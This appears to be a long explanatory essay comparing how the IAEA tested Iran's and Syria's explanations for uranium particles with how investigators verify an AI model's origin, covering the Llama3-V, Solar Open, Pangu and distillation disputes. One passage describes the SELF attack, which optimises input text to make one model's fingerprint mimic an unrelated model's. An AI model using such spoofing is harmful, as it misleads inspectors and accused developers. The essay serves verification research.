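In other respects a model is an ideal test sample. The organisers of the 2011 comparison could make only six discs at a time and had to consider differences between batches. Testing doesn't use up a model, and its copies are identical, so any disagreement between laboratories must come from their methods, reference models or judgement.

A test model is no longer a fair test once its answer leaks or laboratories have adjusted their methods until they get it right, even though the file hasn't changed. A chemist can make another disc from the same certified uranium, but replacing a compromised innocent model may require a new pretraining run. Organisers could keep most test models private and publish each one, with its history, only when they retire it. Laboratories could then use the retired models for practice.

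Codes would hide a model's identity less well than they hide a swipe's. An examiner may recognise a well-known model from its layout, vocabulary or writing style, and then recall its history from published documents instead of working it out from the weights. Ahmed's experiments with famous image datasets showed a similar problem.

The organiser can try to disguise a model, but this may destroy the evidence. For instance, shuffling the model's hidden units makes the file look unfamiliar but also defeats the permutation test, so a laboratory that uses this test would fail even if it ran the test correctly. The organiser could avoid this problem by using unpublished models, but they cost more. If it can't afford them, it could include several independent models with the same layout and vocabulary, so that recognising the family would not reveal the answer.

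Blind testing during real casework would be harder still. The IAEA can hide a test cloth among hundreds of real ones each year, but an AI inspectorate might receive only a handful of suspect models, so its laboratories would easily guess that most of their cases were tests. The inspectorate could make tests harder to spot by also sending the laboratories every model that states submit for routine checks, including those that nobody suspects. Test models would then be a small part of a steady flow, and examiners would have a reason to treat each one as a real case.

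## How were Iran's and Syria's innocent explanations for uranium particles tested?

A swipe cannot show how a particle got to where an inspector found it, so the IAEA asks the state to explain any result that doesn't fit its declaration. The state may claim innocent contamination, meaning that the uranium is real but arrived without the state doing anything forbidden. Inspectors then work out what else would have to be true if the claim were correct, and check whether it is.

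Iran and Syria have offered several innocent explanations for uranium particles since 2003, with mixed results. The IAEA came to largely support Iran's account of its most alarming particles, even though it had caught Iranian officials making false statements about other matters in the same investigation.

### The first particles at Natanz

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz: a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000. It also acknowledged that a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran had made centrifuge parts. Officials said that the programme was Iran's own work, based on published science, and that nobody had ever tested a centrifuge with nuclear material.

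Inspectors took baseline swipes at the pilot plant from March 2003, before the operators put any uranium into the machines. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report to its Board of Governors, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, some of the swipes carried particles of high enriched uranium, a material Iran had not declared. The agency gave Iran the results on 11 June and asked for an explanation.

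In August Iran answered that the particles must have come from imported centrifuge parts. This was plausible, because second-hand centrifuges carry traces of uranium from the plant where they ran. But it contradicted Iran's earlier claim that the programme had relied only on published science. At the same meetings, Iranian officials moved the programme's start date back from 1997 to 1985 and admitted obtaining drawings and components from abroad.

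If Iran's claim was right, the imported parts and the places they came from should carry the same kinds of uranium as the plant. Parts made in Iran should be clean, or carry only what had rubbed off the imported ones. Further analysis soon found two types of high enriched uranium at Natanz and differences between the casings of individual centrifuges, which made the particles harder to explain. The agency noted that several scenarios could account for them and undertook to consider each one.

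Testing the claim at Kalaye Electric was harder. In March 2003 officials kept inspectors out of one workshop building, saying it was used for storage and no keys were available. They did not allow swipes until August, and by then the premises had been altered considerably. Iran said it was turning the storage building into a laboratory. The agency warned that the changes could make sampling less accurate, but the swipes still picked up low-enriched and high-enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory.

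A second IAEA report with the same title, issued in November 2003, describes what followed. Iran supplied a list of imported and domestic parts and said which batches it blamed for the contamination. In early October, Iranian officials told inspectors that Iran had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye Electric. In fact, Iran had stored them elsewhere in Tehran, and it showed them to inspectors at Natanz at the end of the month. Inspectors could then take swipe samples from all the major components.

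### Missing gas and depleted uranium

Meanwhile, inspectors were investigating why 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride was missing from two small cylinders. Iran had imported the material in 1991 without reporting it. Iranian officials suggested that the valves had leaked in a storeroom where summer temperatures reached 55°C, close to the point at which solid uranium hexafluoride turns to gas at normal pressure.

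At Iran's request, inspectors swiped the storage area and found particles of uranium hexafluoride. The agency still judged the leak story not technically credible. Its centrifuge experts were also suspicious because they did not believe Iran could have developed the machines at Natanz without testing them on this gas.

In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric between 1999 and 2002, and had blamed the valves to conceal the tests. Iran said the tests had enriched uranium to no more than 1.2% uranium-235. The admission did not explain the particles in the storeroom, and the agency was still asking about them in June 2004. The particles were consistent with a leak, but something else must also have been able to put them there.

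The evidence better supported Iran's explanation for depleted uranium that inspectors found in hot cells at the Tehran Research Reactor and at a nearby facility for making medical and industrial isotopes. Iran had declared no depleted uranium there, but suggested that some of the particles came from shielded containers sent by other countries. Manufacturers use depleted uranium to block radiation because it is very dense. The agency compared the new swipe results with those it already had from the countries Iran named, and concluded that the containers could have been the source.

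A third case also involved depleted uranium, this time in a sample of uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used to make uranium metal or uranium hexafluoride. Iran had denied doing any experiments to produce it. After the laboratory results came back, Iran acknowledged that it had made some from depleted uranium oxide that it had imported in 1977 and previously reported as lost in processing. Inspectors therefore needed different evidence to distinguish this undeclared experiment from the innocent source of depleted uranium in another Tehran laboratory.

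### The 36% particles

By early 2004 the IAEA had many more results from the centrifuge parts, and they did not fully fit Iran's explanation. Its February report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), lists three discrepancies.

First, parts made in Iran carried mostly low enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low and high enriched uranium. If the domestic parts had picked up all their uranium from the imported ones, they should have had a similar mixture. Second, the kinds of uranium at Kalaye Electric differed from those at Natanz, although Iran blamed the same imported parts for both.

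The third discrepancy was the most serious. Particles enriched to 36% uranium-235 came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye Electric, and there were enough of them to suggest that the room had once held more than a trace of this material. The imported parts carried negligible amounts of it. The agency noted that 36% was typical of material used in certain research reactors outside Iran. The particles could therefore have come from abroad, but not obviously on centrifuge parts.

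The agency could not settle the matter with samples from Iran alone. It asked the country that had apparently supplied the parts to let inspectors take swipes there, and called such samples indispensable. Iran had described how the parts had moved around inside the country, but the IAEA judged in another report that June that this information was unlikely to help unless it learned more about where the parts had come from. Iran maintained that it did not know, though it named some of the middlemen.

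The agency's reports did not name the supplier, but the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the agency had traced the components to Pakistan. In the June report, the agency considered parts from that country unlikely to explain the 36% particles, which had by then also been found at Farayand Technique, another Iranian centrifuge company. The agency began asking other states about the particles.

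### Parts from Pakistan

Pakistan did not let inspectors take swipes at its enrichment plants, but in May 2005 it sent centrifuge components to the agency for testing. *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that August, cited an unnamed senior Western diplomat who said the tests had traced the highly enriched uranium on Iran's centrifuge parts to imported equipment. The United States had alleged that Iran produced the uranium itself.

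The agency's official conclusion, in a report to the Board that September, was more cautious. On balance, the results tended to support Iran's statement that most of the high enriched uranium had come from abroad, but the agency could not yet reach a definite conclusion about all of the contamination, particularly the low enriched uranium. Early the next year, inspectors were still looking for the source of the low enriched particles and some of the high enriched ones (IAEA, 2006).

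The low enriched uranium was harder to trace. Iran had admitted enriching small amounts of uranium, so a low enriched particle might have come from Pakistan or from Iran's own tests. At the time, nobody had shown that Iran could produce high enriched uranium, while Pakistan had been producing it for years.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement only weeks after test results supported Iran's account of the particles. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) dates the resolution to 24 September 2005. The Board based its finding on Iran's many failures to report nuclear material and activities, including secret centrifuge tests, laser enrichment experiments and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. None of these failures depended on Iran having made the high enriched uranium.

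Inspectors had also found uranium particles on equipment at a technical university in Tehran, and the question of this contamination remained open until 2008. In a report that February, the agency described Iran's explanation and supporting documents as "not inconsistent" with its own data. It no longer considered the question outstanding, but still planned to look for corroboration.

### A spike at Fordow

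An explanation is easier to check when the particles come from a declared plant that inspectors visit regularly. In January 2023 inspectors took swipe samples at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant where Iran had declared it was enriching uranium to 60%. Some of the particles contained up to 83.7% uranium-235, close to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer.

The day before they took those samples, inspectors discovered that Iran had changed the connections between two of the plant's cascades without telling the agency. This made the particles more worrying, because changing the connections can change the enrichment level.

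Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations in enrichment. It thought these had occurred when the plant started producing 60% uranium in November 2022 or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. A cascade can briefly produce more highly enriched gas than intended while operators adjust the flow. If that happened here, inspectors should find some unusual particles but no stock of uranium at that level. Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, said in March 2023 that Iran had not accumulated any.

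By the end of May, the agency had assessed Iran's information as not inconsistent with its explanation and had no further questions at that stage. Iran's account was specific and concerned events only weeks before the samples were taken, at a plant where the agency could compare the account with other measurements. The agency accepted that the explanation fitted the evidence, but it did not confirm that the fluctuations had happened.

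### Uranium at undeclared places

The agency had much less information about three places that Iran had never declared. In 2019 it began asking about possible undeclared nuclear work in Iran's past. It took swipe samples that February at Turquzabad, an open-air warehouse site in Tehran, and in August 2020 at Varamin and Marivan. Samples from all three sites contained particles of anthropogenic uranium.

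Inspectors also had questions about a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, but saw no point in sampling there because Iran had razed it in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, gives the agency's findings on all four sites.

At Marivan the agency thought Iran had carried out explosive experiments to prepare for using neutron detectors, which can help test a nuclear weapon design. In the spring of 2023 Iran gave what the agency called a "possible explanation" for the depleted uranium particles found there, and the agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding. Iran has told the agency that the buildings there were once assigned to mine work.

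The agency accepted that explanation but did not change its view of the explosive experiments. The evidence for those did not depend on the particles, and even a complete innocent explanation for the uranium would not have shown that the explosions were innocent. Iran later called the file closed, but only the question about the uranium had been answered.

In January 2022, the agency had also stopped treating Lavisan-Shian as outstanding, even though it had concluded that Iran drilled and chemically processed undeclared uranium metal there. Iran had provided little information, the buildings were gone and many years had passed, so the agency did not expect further inquiries to be productive. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) point out in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that a matter that is "no longer outstanding" is not necessarily resolved.

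### Salt works, scrap and sabotage

The agency believes that Varamin was a secret pilot plant where Iran processed uranium ore and converted it into other compounds between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. The particles that inspectors found 16 years later were consistent with uranium conversion.

Iran says Varamin produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004, when production stopped making economic sense. Inspectors looked for traces of sodium sulphate but could not find any. Iran replied that this did not prove the salt works had never existed. That is true, particularly since sodium sulphate dissolves easily in water and could wash away. But even a real salt works would not have left particles typical of uranium conversion, so Iran would still have needed another explanation for them.

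Turquzabad had a wider variety of uranium. Some particles were natural uranium that people had processed, some were slightly depleted uranium, and some were low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, which forms in reactors. The agency concluded that shipping containers at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It saw signs that some containers had come from Varamin, but the work it believed Iran did there could not account for all these types of uranium.

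Satellite images also showed people scraping and landscaping the ground from early November 2018, three months before inspectors took swipe samples. The agency concluded that some of the containers had left intact that year for an unknown destination. Iran insisted that workers had dismantled all of them on site. It promised information on what had happened to the pieces but had not provided it by February 2025.

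In June 2023 Iran told the agency it had exhausted all its efforts to find the particles' origin. Two years later it emphasized sabotage much more. The *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its reply to a new agency report, describes Turquzabad as an industrial area with stores for detergents, food, textiles, tyres and scrap. Iran attributed the scraping to a tenant tidying the property before returning it to the landlord. It said its security authorities had recently found more clues that someone had deliberately contaminated Turquzabad and Varamin, and that it had presented traces of sabotage to a senior agency official on 28 May 2025.

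Sabotage is worth considering as an explanation, because swipes are so sensitive that a saboteur would need very little uranium, and Iran has enemies who have attacked its nuclear programme. Iran blames Israel in particular, and says that the agency relied on documents and photographs that Israel forged. If an adversary supplied the information that led inspectors to a site, it is reasonable to ask whether that adversary could also have planted uranium there.

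But the agency collected the particles itself, so even if every document were forged, Iran would still need to explain the uranium. A saboteur would have had to plant several types of uranium at Turquzabad. They would also have had to plant particles consistent with uranium conversion at Varamin, which had been largely demolished years earlier. Iran also objected to the agency's new claim that some particles at Turquzabad matched particles from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran had made uranium metal. If the match is correct, a saboteur would have needed material from the laboratory or a very good imitation of it.

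Iran has not publicly identified the source of the supposedly planted uranium or shown how anyone brought it to either place. It said cameras went up at Turquzabad only after the site had appeared in the news, so they could not have recorded an earlier intrusion. It offered more documents on the sabotage network. It also fairly noted that the agency had no explanation of its own for some uranium enriched up to 18%.

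### The 2025 assessment and the war

The opening of the IAEA's report of 31 May 2025 notes that the Board asked for a full account of these questions in November 2024. According to a summary of the report, the IAEA found that Iran had still not given technically credible explanations for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad.

Much of the new report concerned links between the places. Albright and his co-authors, who urged the Board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, describe them in detail. The agency assessed that Iran had packed equipment from Varamin into containers according to how contaminated it was, and had classed five of the 13 containers as essential. The agency also believed that the uranium metal Iran used at Lavisan-Shian was part of about ten kilograms of undeclared metal from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. Iran denied that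 any material was missing from the laboratory, and complained that it was hearing several of these claims for the first time.

The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses the agency's other main finding, that it had no credible indications that such a programme was continuing. The unexplained particles were therefore evidence of past violations and were of little use in judging what Iran was doing in 2025.

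In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance again. Its resolution criticised Iran for cleaning up locations and for repeatedly failing to give technically credible explanations for the particles. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iranian nuclear facilities.

Checking Iran's current uranium stocks and enrichment has since become more urgent than explaining old particles. In early 2026 the Associated Press reported in Newsday that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed facilities, so the IAEA could not verify how much uranium was there or whether enrichment had stopped. The agency's Board had asked in November 2025 for regular reports on the location, quantity and enrichment of Iran's uranium, according to the IAEA (2026). Until inspectors get access, they have little chance of settling what happened at Turquzabad.

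### The bombed building at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building in Syria's eastern province of Dair Alzour. The following April, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korea's help. By then Syria had levelled the site. Syrian officials said the building had been a military installation with no nuclear purpose.

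Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. Their swipes picked up a significant number of particles of anthropogenic natural uranium, a kind of material Syria had not declared. Syria said the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles.

This claim was specific and somewhat plausible at first, since missiles had hit the building and some weapons contain uranium. But manufacturers use depleted uranium in such weapons because it is dense and enrichment plants produce plenty of it as waste. These weapons also leave metal fragments and burnt particles with a recognisable form when they strike a target. Analysts could therefore predict what uranium from missiles should look like without help from Syria or Israel.

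In February 2009 the agency reported a low probability that missiles had brought the uranium, because the particles' isotopes, chemical composition and shape were all inconsistent with uranium munitions. Using all three made the argument much stronger than a single measurement would have, since an unusual weapon made of natural uranium would have explained the isotopes but not the chemistry or the shapes.

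Rejecting the missile story did not prove that the building was a reactor, because the particles could have come from other nuclear work or from contaminated equipment. The agency also considered the building's size and layout, and its connection to a pumping station that could have supplied enough cooling water for a reactor. It asked to return to the site and to visit three other places that seemed connected to it, but Syria refused.

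In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The Council took no action, and the technical inquiry made little progress for more than a decade.

### What Syria's new government revealed

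New evidence emerged mainly because inspectors gained better access. In 2024 they took swipes at three locations connected with the old dispute, and the next year the agency reported particles of anthropogenic natural uranium at one of them. President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government agreed to let inspectors visit suspected nuclear sites.

On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA about nuclear material at another undeclared site. Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds 'tons' of nuclear material in Syria* reports that Grossi visited the following month and promised to place the material under safeguards. At a press conference on 18 August, he put the amount at a few tons.

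The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), an Associated Press story from 1 September, describes a confidential agency report. Inspectors had verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in fuel rods with cladding, the metal casing that seals reactor fuel. North Korea's similar reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes. Uranium is so dense that 73 tonnes, packed solid, would take up less than four cubic metres, which helps explain how it stayed hidden for so long.

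Workers had dug up part of the buried site at Dair Alzour. Inspectors who visited on 29 August confirmed that the exposed cooling system was consistent with a reactor. The agency concluded that the former government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store. It linked the three related locations to uranium conversion or fuel making, the storage of construction materials, and planned reprocessing.

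(The Associated Press story places the 2024 samples at the reactor site. The agency's 2025 findings concerned one of the related locations.)

These discoveries confirm the programme, but they do not directly show where the particles from 2008 came from. They might have come from fuel rods that Syria had already delivered to the reactor, or from the clothes and equipment of people who had been to the fuel plant. A missile could also have carried uranium into a building that really was a reactor, though the particles' properties make this very unlikely. The programme makes a Syrian source much more plausible because it shows that Syria had plenty of natural uranium.

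Inspectors could now test Syria's missile explanation more directly, because the fuel rods give them a comparison sample that they lacked in 2008. Laboratories could compare the impurities in the rods with those in any particles left in the archive. A close match would link the site to the rods or their production. A mismatch would not show that the particles came from missiles, since Syria may have had uranium from more than one source.

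### Why some explanations held up

The agency's verdicts on the main explanations are as follows. Several are weaker than a simple yes or no.

| Trace | The state's explanation | Main check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium in Tehran hot cells | Shielded containers from abroad | Swipes from the countries concerned | Could be the source |
| Missing uranium hexafluoride | Leaking valves | Technical assessment and centrifuge expertise | Iran withdrew it |
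| High enriched uranium at Natanz and Kalaye Electric | Imported centrifuge parts | Parts from Pakistan | Largely supported |
| Low enriched uranium at the same places | Imported centrifuge parts | Parts from Pakistan | Still open in early 2006 |
| 83.7% particles at Fordow | Brief fluctuations | Information about a declared plant | Not inconsistent |
| Depleted uranium at Marivan | An account Iran gave in 2023 | The agency's own evaluation | Possible |
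| Particles at Varamin and Turquzabad | Non-nuclear use of the sites, then sabotage | Swipes, satellite images and records | Not technically credible |
| Natural uranium at Dair Alzour | Israeli missiles | Known properties of uranium weapons | Low probability |

The explanations that fared best described a mechanism in enough detail for inspectors to find evidence against it. Iran's claim about imported parts led inspectors to particular batches of equipment. The results counted against Iran at first, but the claim became more convincing because it passed a test it could have failed. Iran's sabotage claim, as presented so far, would fit any type of uranium at almost any place, so finding more particles could neither support nor refute it.

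Detail alone doesn't make an explanation credible, however. The missile story was specific, and the leak story even included a storeroom temperature, but both failed when inspectors compared them with other things they knew. The leak story could not account for both the empty cylinders and the state of Iran's centrifuges.

Comparison samples were most useful when they came from someone other than the accused state. Iran's own centrifuge parts could not show where the uranium on them had originated, but samples from Pakistan could. The IAEA had asked to take swipes at the place Iran's parts came from, and instead received parts that Pakistan chose to send. This may be partly why some of the particles remained unexplained.

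Inspectors can sometimes use physics to check a country's account without a comparison sample. In 2003 Iran estimated that it had separated about 200 micrograms of plutonium from three kilograms of uranium irradiated in its research reactor. The agency calculated that the irradiation Iran described should have produced substantially more. It later concluded that Iran had understated the amount, though the true figure was still only milligrams. It also concluded that the plutonium was younger than the 12 to 16 years Iran had declared.

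Access to evidence affected every case. Inspectors could still swipe the rooms and equipment at Kalaye Electric after the alterations there, but at Lavisan-Shian they had nothing useful left to sample. Destroying a site may prevent inspectors from proving an accusation, but it also destroys evidence that could have supported an innocent explanation. If Turquzabad was only a scrapyard, intact containers or records of their dismantling would have been Iran's best defence.

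The Natanz case also shows the risk of judging an explanation by the honesty of whoever offers it. In autumn 2003, Iran had just withdrawn its story about leaking valves, and had hidden centrifuges it claimed to have scrapped. An observer could reasonably have dismissed its explanation about imported parts as another lie. The agency kept testing that explanation for two more years, and the evidence from Pakistan mostly supported it.

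## What innocent explanations could a suspicious AI model have?

A model can share phrases, a vocabulary or even weights with another company's model even though its developer broke no rules. Investigators can test the developer's explanation by checking its predictions, as the IAEA did with Iran's claim about imported centrifuge parts, which was largely confirmed. The predictions in the table are inferred from how developers build models.

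| Explanation | What investigators should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' text was already on the web | The same trace in dated copies of the web and in other developers' models | Details that nobody had published |
| A public dataset contained another model's outputs | A dataset, available before the training, that contains the trace | Traces of things that are not in the dataset |
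| The developer lawfully used an open or licensed model | Weights that match the named model, and a licence that allows the use | A match with a private model, or a claim to have trained from scratch |
| Two teams shared code, a tokenizer or data | A matching layout or vocabulary, but independent weights | Weights that match as well |
| A contractor or colleague did it | Contracts, messages and delivered files that fit the trace | The same trace in parts the developer made itself |
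| Someone planted the trace | A trace in only some copies of the model, or only on inputs the accuser chose | Several kinds of trace in copies the accuser never handled |

A missing credit is weak evidence that a developer is hiding a parent model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face. Some licences do require a credit, though. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that Meta's terms require companies to label products that use its model "Built with Meta Llama 3".

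An explanation can also clear a developer of theft even though its declaration to inspectors was false. For example, a developer might lawfully fine-tune an open model but tell inspectors that it trained the model from scratch. A declaration that no forbidden model was used would also be false if a contractor had used one without telling the developer.

Someone can sometimes plant a trace without access to the model. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, an earlier method whose fingerprint depends partly on the text an examiner feeds in. By optimising that text, the researchers made the fingerprint of Qwen1.5-7B, an Alibaba model, look very similar to that of the unrelated Llama 2 7B without changing either model's weights. An accuser could do the same, so examiners should choose the inputs themselves or use methods that need none.

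### Llama3-V and the bamboo characters

In 2024 three students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days, a user on Hugging Face accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The forum thread *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work* contains the accusation and the reply from MiniCPM's developers.

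The accuser first compared the code. The two models had the same structure and the same configuration apart from renamed variables. They also had the same tokenizer, including special tokens that MiniCPM's developers had newly defined. According to the accuser, one of the students answered that the tokenizer came from an older model, MiniCPM-V 2. This explanation was specific enough to check, and it failed because the older model's tokenizer file was completely different. MiniCPM-V 2 also came out before Llama 3, whose tokenizer was the basis of the disputed one.

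Shared code and a shared tokenizer do not prove that anyone copied weights, so MiniCPM's developers investigated further. They could run Llama3-V's weights with MiniCPM's code after renaming the parameters. This showed that the two models' weights had the same layout, but not that they had the same values.

The strongest evidence came from the models' outputs. MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to read characters that Chinese scribes wrote on bamboo between 475 and 221 BC, using images they had made from recently scanned relics and not yet released. They showed 1,000 such images to several models based on Llama 3. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave exactly the same answer for 87% of the images, while no other pair of models agreed on any.

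The two models also made many of the same mistakes. MiniCPM got 194 images wrong and Llama3-V got 236 wrong, with 182 errors in common. If the errors had been independent, about 46 would have overlapped. Some characters are probably hard for any model, which would raise the overlap, but 182 is nearly all of MiniCPM's errors. The developers also added random noise to the weights of a copy of MiniCPM, and the noisy copy's results were almost identical to Llama3-V's.

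Text on the web could not explain this, because the training images had never been posted there. The students could in theory have had innocent access to the private data, but they never claimed this. After the students hid their model's page, MiniCPM's developers posted a copy of the weights and pointed out that several thousand people had downloaded the original, so anyone who doubted the posted copy could check it against another.

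Two of the students apologised. Peng reports in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* that they had taken the model down and admitted that its architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, but their admission did not mention the weights. They also blamed the third member of the team, Mustafa Aljadery. In Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*, Siddharth Sharma says that Aljadery wrote the code and had not answered requests for the training code or proof of originality. Sharma's account may explain who was responsible, but it does not make the model original.

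### Solar Open and a misleading similarity score

An accusation based on a model's weights can also be wrong. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Korean company Upstage had developed Solar Open for a government programme that required models trained from scratch, so even licensed use of GLM's weights would have broken the rules.

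Ko compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he found a similarity of 96.8% in some places. His measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, x and y:

cosine = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

LayerNorm parameters are mostly positive and close together, and two long lists of such numbers point in nearly the same direction whatever their source. If two unrelated lists both have mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity will be about:

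m² / (m² + s²)

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, this is 0.969. Those values are illustrative, but they show how a score like Ko's could arise without copying.

The standard remedy is to subtract each list's mean before comparing them, which gives the Pearson correlation. A follow-up analysis, *solar vs glm*, did this and found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM. As controls, it also compared GLM with INTELLECT, which was derived from GLM, and with Phi, an independent model. The correlations were about 1.0 for INTELLECT and 0.02 for Phi, so Solar looked like an independent model. The analysis added that LayerNorm parameters alone are not enough to decide whether one model derives from another.

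Digital Today reports that the day after the accusation, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 officials and industry figures, while some 2,000 people watched online. He said only about 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's vocabulary (41%) also appeared in the other model's, whereas tokenizers of the same family share more than 70%. He attributed the similar code to an open-source codebase that Upstage had used under its licence, and said the company had corrected the credit.

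Some of Kim's arguments were better than others. A small part of a model can be excellent evidence if it is distinctive, even if it makes up only 0.0004% of the model, as Kim pointed out the disputed parameters did. Their small share also doesn't support his claim that the other 99.9996% was completely different. A different tokenizer doesn't rule out copied weights either, because a developer can replace the tokenizer and retrain. The checkpoints were more useful, because a run that started from GLM's weights should have produced early checkpoints that resembled GLM.

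Ko apologised on 3 January, saying the matter's national importance had led him to make it public before cross-checking it. The science ministry still planned another round of verification, according to KoreaTechDesk. This was sensible because a public briefing gives experts little time to examine records.

### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE has not ended as clearly. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). *Intrinsic Fingerprint* claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B through upcycling, in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a larger mixture of experts and continues training it.

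Each layer of these models has four attention matrices, which help the model relate different parts of a text. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, layer by layer, which gave four curves for each model. They then correlated the curves of different models. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most comparisons among 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

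The method also found strong similarities where one model was known to derive from another, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled. But 12 models are a small background sample, and some correlations within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Each curve has only one point per layer. Yoon and colleagues assume the curves are smooth when they stretch a short one to match a longer one, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Developers who use similar layouts and training settings might also get similar curves without sharing weights.

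Supporters of the accusation also had some evidence from code. Zhang (2025) reports that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice confirms that Huawei reused code from Qwen, but investigators would expect to find it whether or not Huawei also copied the weights. Someone trying to hide the model's origin would probably have removed it.

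Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei also said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, and had correctly licensed and marked the open-source parts of its code. The published accounts of its statement do not mention training logs or checkpoints that outsiders could examine.

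Yoon and colleagues also noticed that Pangu's tokenizer differed from Qwen's, which seemed to count against their accusation. They guessed that Huawei had given the unmatched tokens new random embeddings, which is possible, but they did not test it. They wrote that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", although nobody can tell what the contributors knew by comparing weights.

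The analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Alibaba, an interested party, owns the South China Morning Post, which disclosed the ownership in its report on the dispute, *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

It should be possible to get better evidence, because both companies published their weights. Zhu and colleagues' activation-matching test would be a natural next step, since it works on models with different architectures. Huawei could also release early checkpoints. There appears to be no public record of anyone running that test on these models or of Huawei releasing the checkpoints.

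### Distillation and account records

Bin Adil and Aamir say that weight forensics cannot detect distillation, so a company that suspects distillation has to rely on outputs or on records of who used its service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. The same month, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models.

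Unlike weights or similar answers, account records can directly show that someone collected a model's outputs. But the collection may have an innocent explanation. Companies often query competitors' models to compare them with their own. A contractor may have opened the accounts, or a reseller may have passed on requests from many customers.

The number and content of the requests can help distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax. A company might need 150,000 exchanges for evaluation, but 13 million is much harder to explain as evaluation. But Anthropic also said some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would be more useful for training a model than for grading one.

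Even then, the records would not show that a company trained a particular model on the answers. Anthropic published totals and descriptions instead of its full logs, so outsiders could not check how it linked the accounts to the companies. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would need access to the logs and to the accused developer's training data.

Comparing outputs can also produce errors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares 165 models that companies offer online, using only single-token answers. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the method missed 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones, or nearly 2,000 false matches in 27,060 mismatched comparisons.

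Lawful training can also make a model's outputs misleading about its origin. Nvidia has documented that it made one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but in this test the model was closer to Qwen models than to any version of Llama. The researchers attribute this to heavy training after pretraining. Writer's Palmyra X5, which the company markets as its own, was indistinguishable in the test from an open-weight Qwen model. If Writer did use that model, it may well have done so lawfully, and the dispute would be about how it described its product.

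### A model that says it is ChatGPT or Claude

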